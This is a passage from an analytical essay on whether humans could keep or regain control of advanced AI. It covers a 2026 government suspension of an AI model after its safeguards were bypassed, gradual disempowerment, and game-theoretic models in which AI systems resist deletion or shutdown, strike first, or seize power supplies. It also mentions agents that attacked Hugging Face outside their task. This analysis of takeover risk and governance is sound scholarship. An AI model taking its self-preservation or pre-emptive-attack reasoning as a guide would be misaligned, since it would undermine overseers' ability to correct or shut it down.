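Governments have used powers of this kind against AI models too. In 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline there for about a month. In June 2026 the US government used export controls on an AI model for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of security organisations, had fewer.

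According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and one other model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

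The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objects in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had improved its safeguards and promised the government early access to future models for testing.

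Without using force, going to court or passing a new law, the government sent a letter that cut off access to one of the world's most capable AI models three days after its launch, affecting what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people. The order may not have had a firm legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long held, including in three published opinions, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but Anthropic complied at once. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to.

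This is strong evidence that a state can act quickly against an AI model when it wants to, but weaker evidence that states will act against the right models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order or explain why it had singled out Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials were probably not very frightened of the model, and that the order continued their feud with Anthropic over limits the company had wanted on military uses of Claude.

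The order was also an easy test of premise 7. It went to a company with offices in the United States and executives who could face penalties, and the company obeyed. There is no evidence that the models tried to stay on. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and customers could go back to older models.

AI agents would be much harder to withdraw if they were running on rented servers in several countries, paying their own bills and doing work that a power company could not do without. A government also cannot use an export order to recall a model that people have already downloaded. One of the models that reproduced the Amazon result was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which releases models for anyone to download.

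### Slow adoption and deliberate control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think people will keep control without such dramatic intervention. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, could transform society, but over decades and in ways that people would decide. They distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is roughly its ability to change the world around it. A capable system gets power when somebody connects it to bank accounts, machinery or other people's computers, and people can decide not to make those connections.

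Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow because it happens in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, and other organisations then have to change how they work before they benefit. The last stage is usually the slowest. Electric motors did little for productivity for almost 40 years after the first power stations, because owners first had to rebuild factories designed around one big steam engine and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

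Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect control to depend on giving AI systems perfect goals. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI with methods like those engineers already use to limit dangerous equipment, such as circuit breakers, restricted permissions, monitoring and audits. They also think companies have a commercial reason to be careful, because firms with unsafe products can lose their business, as Cruise did.

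Later evidence partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. AI agents that excel at law exams and programming have struggled to find customers for a shop. But Anthropic has handed research to Claude quickly, which shows that adoption can be very fast where the work is digital and the employer is keen. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not clearly outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten champion debaters at changing opinions, though people can agree with a statement without acting against their interests.

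The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which matters a great deal for premise 7 because force is what humans would fall back on.

In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. Later that year they wrote a statement of common ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", roughly meaning systems that outdo people at almost all cognitive work. They also agreed that such systems would not be normal if developed and deployed soon, and that for now AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. Much of the remaining disagreement is about when strong AGI will arrive and whether people will still be making the important decisions when it does.

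### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives the main reason to think they will not. The paper describes how the drift discussed under premise 6 could spread through a whole society. It does not assume that any AI system wants power or deceives anyone. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present. People steer them deliberately, by voting, buying and protesting.
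2. These systems also serve people because they need them. A company has to pay its workers, a government depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a song or a creed survives only if somebody repeats it.
3. As AI does more of this work at lower cost, the need disappears. A company or ministry that keeps people in their jobs out of kindness falls behind its rivals.
4. Deliberate steering then weakens too. People without wages have less to spend, so companies make less for them, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs achieves nothing.
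5. Losing influence in one system makes it harder to defend in the others.
6. Eventually people cannot reverse the process, because they would need the influence they have already lost.

Taxation shows how the second and third steps work. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of them on wages, brought in about 84 percent of American federal revenue, and taxes on company profits brought in about 11 percent. This gives the government a strong interest in keeping people healthy, educated and employed. If AI-run companies earned most of the country's income and paid most of its taxes, the government would lose more by offending those companies than by closing schools. Carvalho similarly fears that elites would stop paying for welfare states, but the argument by Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on an elite planning anything.

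Changes in culture could also weaken human control over AI. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended not to spread far, because those people had to pass them on. AI systems could write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, so a harmful idea could spread even if the people who held it did badly. If many people came to think that resisting AI was backward or cruel, politicians would have less reason to restrict AI companies, which could then spend more on promoting that view.

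A rough calculation shows how much feedback between the three systems might matter. Suppose people's influence in each system would shrink by 2 percent a year if nothing changed in the other two. They would lose half of it in about 35 years and nine-tenths in about 115. Now suppose losses in the other two systems speed up the decline, to 4 percent a year when people have lost half their influence there and towards 6 percent as they lose all of it. They would then lose half in about 23 years and nine-tenths in about 56. Feedback makes little difference at first, when the trend would be easiest to reverse, but a large difference later. These rates are invented, but many others would produce the same pattern.

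### Would obedient AI prevent the drift?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, doubted the argument soon after the paper appeared. He thought such an outcome implausible if developers can make each AI system do what they intend without much extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems what was likely to happen and have them act in their interests. If a policy would leave voters powerless in twenty years, their AI systems could warn them now and help them organise.

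This is a good objection, but it holds only if AI systems reliably obey people, and they don't yet. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were acting outside their task. Even a perfectly loyal AI adviser can't give its owner influence. It might tell an unemployed translator how she is losing her say in politics, but that won't help much if she has nothing that a company or government needs.

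People can keep influence after they stop being useful if they have property or a vote, as long as the rules that protect it hold. Retired people neither work nor fight, yet many rich countries spend more on them than on children, because they vote. Others live comfortably on shares. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that other people uphold those rules, including officials who count the votes and younger workers who expect to retire one day. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that owning capital would not save humans either. He compared them to the landed aristocrats of the industrial revolution, who owned most of the land, the old source of wealth, while merchants and manufacturers built a new one.

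The comparison with Britain's aristocrats is less gloomy than it sounds. They lost their political dominance over about a century, but many stayed rich, and a few of their descendants still own large parts of central London. In Bales's terms, they were disenfranchised rather than incapacitated. They also lost power to other humans, who had some reason to treat them decently.

### The price of switching off

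A state may keep its legal right to withdraw power long after using it has become too damaging to the economy. In September 2008 the US government could have let the insurer AIG go bankrupt, but banks around the world relied on AIG's promises to cover their losses, so the Federal Reserve lent it up to $85 billion. The government still took a 79.9 percent stake in AIG and replaced its chief executive. A government might likewise take over an AI-run company on which thousands of others relied and keep it running, if somebody else could manage it. Replacing the management would be much harder if no human understood the company's contracts.

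The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If AI systems did 1 percent of its work, a month without them would cost about $25 billion. If they did 30 percent, it would cost about $750 billion, not counting human work that depends on theirs. Suppose a government believes that leaving a faulty system running might cause $1 trillion of harm. If AI systems do 1 percent of the work, a month's shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of that harm exceeds 2.5 percent. If they do 30 percent, the chance has to exceed 75 percent. Officials may then need much stronger evidence to justify a shutdown, and they may depend on AI systems to gather it.

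Rivalry between states also discourages them from restricting AI. A country that restricts it alone loses business and perhaps military strength to its rival, which two countries can avoid by acting together. Harari made a similar point at Davos about countries that refuse to admit AI-run companies. Even the brief suspension of Fable 5 raised this fear. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, several outlets attributed the suspension's reversal partly to this concern, though the government did not.

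The choice of who got a model back first also suggests how dependence on AI might grow. Mayer Brown reports that the exemption of 26 June covered Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, and went to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Giving defenders the best tools first is reasonable, but if power grids and hospitals need a particular AI system to protect them from other AI systems, switching it off would be most dangerous there.

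So far, the American government has responded by seeking more control over models before their release. In August 2026 it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Because nobody depends on a model before its release, acting then is much easier than withdrawing it once an economy uses it. But control before release doesn't help with a model that passes its tests and becomes difficult to replace several years later.

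### A game in which both sides strike first

If taking power back from AI systems might become too costly or dangerous, humans could try to make an agreement with them instead. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems that plan strategically, have goals that partly differ from those of humans, and might escape human control but could not be sure of winning a fight.

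At present, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent and a new version's would overlap by 80 percent, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain the old one, and has the legal right to do so. A system pursuing its own goals therefore has a reason to stop humans from doing this. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI as two players who can either ignore each other or attack, which means trying to disable the other side permanently. Attacks by humans include shutting AI down.

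| | AI ignores humans | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore AI | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, a third of what peace would have given them. These payoffs are based on the assumptions that striking first helps and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over.

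Threatening AI with punishment does not change the result, since it already expects humans to shut it down. Forbidding humans to delete it might help a little. Suppose humans may still make AI work for them, but must treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying and humans get 3,500. AI then does better by obeying than by fighting back, which would get it 1,000, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

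But this peace is fragile. If a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to divide. They would have to give AI more than 1,000 to stop it fighting and keep more than 3,000 themselves, which adds up to more than they would have. AI might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a promise that costs them money.

### Why trade might keep the peace

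Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own purposes. If either side broke a small contract like this, the courts would still be there and could make it pay. Humans and AI systems could not make an enforceable contract never to attack each other, because the winner of a war would control the courts or leave nobody to sue.

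In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed exchange gives both sides 3 points, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by striking first, so both have a reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In another study, researchers randomly gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace.

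They leave out any preference for having points sooner, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. This is too generous to their argument. If each side values a point from the next exchange at *δ* of a point now, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With daily exchanges, trade wins if a point next year is worth at least about 80 percent of a point today. With one exchange a year, hardly anyone is patient enough, and no number of exchanges will do. The general condition is that trade worth *v* a year beats a successful attack worth *G* only if

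*v* > (1 − *δ*)*G*,

where *δ* is now the value of next year's gains relative to this year's. If *δ* is 0.95, trade with humans has to be worth more than 5 percent of the prize every year. The prize would include most of the world's land, energy and computers, so this is a demanding condition.

Trust also matters, because each side still does better by attacking if it expects an attack. If the decision is a single choice and lasting trade is worth 10,000 points to AI, AI should trade unless it thinks the chance that humans will attack is above 83 percent. If lasting trade is worth only 5,100 points, that threshold falls to just over 9 percent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI rights would build trust by showing AI what humans intend. An abrupt withdrawal like that of June 2026, with no published reasons, would have the opposite effect on an AI system that knew about it.

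### What humans would have to offer

Humans could also lose most of their power through a peaceful bargain. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If AI were instead 95 percent sure to win and the war would destroy only 2 percent, AI would expect about 93 percent from fighting and humans about 5. Both sides could still gain from peace, but humans would get only about 5 to 7 percent of the resources.

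Humans can keep trading with AI systems only if they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on *comparative advantage*, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to others. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 instead, although the accountant takes twice as long. An AI system with better uses for its chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers.

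Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from some trade, but it does not guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. If an AI system could use the electricity and land that keep a technician alive to produce more than she does, it would prefer to have those resources itself. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and write that an AI system short of energy would have a reason to seize the power supply. One short of chips could keep trading, they write, because humans do not need chips to survive.

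The proposal also makes premise 5 true to make a fight over premise 7 less likely. AI systems with property could buy more computing power or political influence until they no longer needed to bargain. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, and would recognise their contracts only if the systems did not use their wealth to become more dangerous. Somebody would still have to enforce these conditions, so bargaining cannot fully replace the ability to shut AI systems down.

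### Barnett's law-abiding paperclip maker

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, reaches a similar conclusion with a less formal argument. He asks what a roughly human-level AI would do if it wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it stole wire or attacked people, it would probably be caught and switched off, and then it could make no paperclips. If the law let it own a factory, it could make far more by running one. On this view, an AI system whose goals nobody shares can still live peacefully with others, as long as the law makes peace the better way to achieve those goals. Barnett points out that scholars usually explain war by failures of bargaining, since countries with different aims are at peace most of the time.

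His argument works best when the authorities are likely to catch a crime, and fines depend on the same condition. A system that cared only about paperclips and could double its wealth by secretly harming people would do so even with a 40 percent chance of being caught and losing everything, because it would still gain on average. The two sides also could not simply negotiate a better outcome, because an AI that offered to hold back in return for payment would be committing extortion and could later demand more.

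Barnett admits that harming humans would become easier as they mattered less to the economy, but argues that there would also be less reason to do it, just as hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone's plans today. He also thinks AI systems might adopt a norm against harming weaker parties, since each of them could expect newer systems to overtake it. People might also, he thinks, enhance their own abilities enough to keep up. The comparison with hunter-gatherers is not very reassuring, because many of them lost their land to farmers, miners and loggers who had nothing against them but wanted to use it.

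### A city that belongs to mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think much more capable AI systems would have no reason to include humans in their legal order. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online material, responds to the argument from property rights. They think a single AI system might come to dominate and need no legal order, and that even if there were many systems that respected each other's property, they could leave humans out. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not get a reputation as a thief, and in the same way, an AI system that took a human's house might not alarm the others.

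They add that AI systems might be able to inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a new system that they all trusted. Humans could not take part in such deals, because they could not tell whether a design was trustworthy. Nobody can reliably tell this about today's models either, so the argument depends on abilities that AI systems do not yet have.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main illustration is a city whose laws give most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. The mice decide by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares say the humans would sooner or later hold nearly all the power, though they don't claim to know when or how the arrangement would end.

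This is hard to dispute for AI systems as far above humans as humans are above mice. Salib and Goldstein largely agree, accepting that rights would not restrain a system that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade. The two sides differ over how long AI might remain between today's level and that one. Salib and Goldstein expect a wide middle range, in which bargains could prevent a war and perhaps give people time to find better protection. If AI moves through that range in only a few months, there will hardly be time to pass the necessary laws.

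The comparison to a city of mice also leaves out the possibility that the stronger party cares about the weaker one. Babies and people in comas own property that they could not defend, but the adults around them mostly leave it alone. Some do so because they love them, and others because they want the same protection for their own children or for themselves after an accident. Barnett suggests that AI systems might have similar reasons to protect older and weaker AI systems. Whether they would also protect humans would depend on their goals, and by that stage humans could not force them to.
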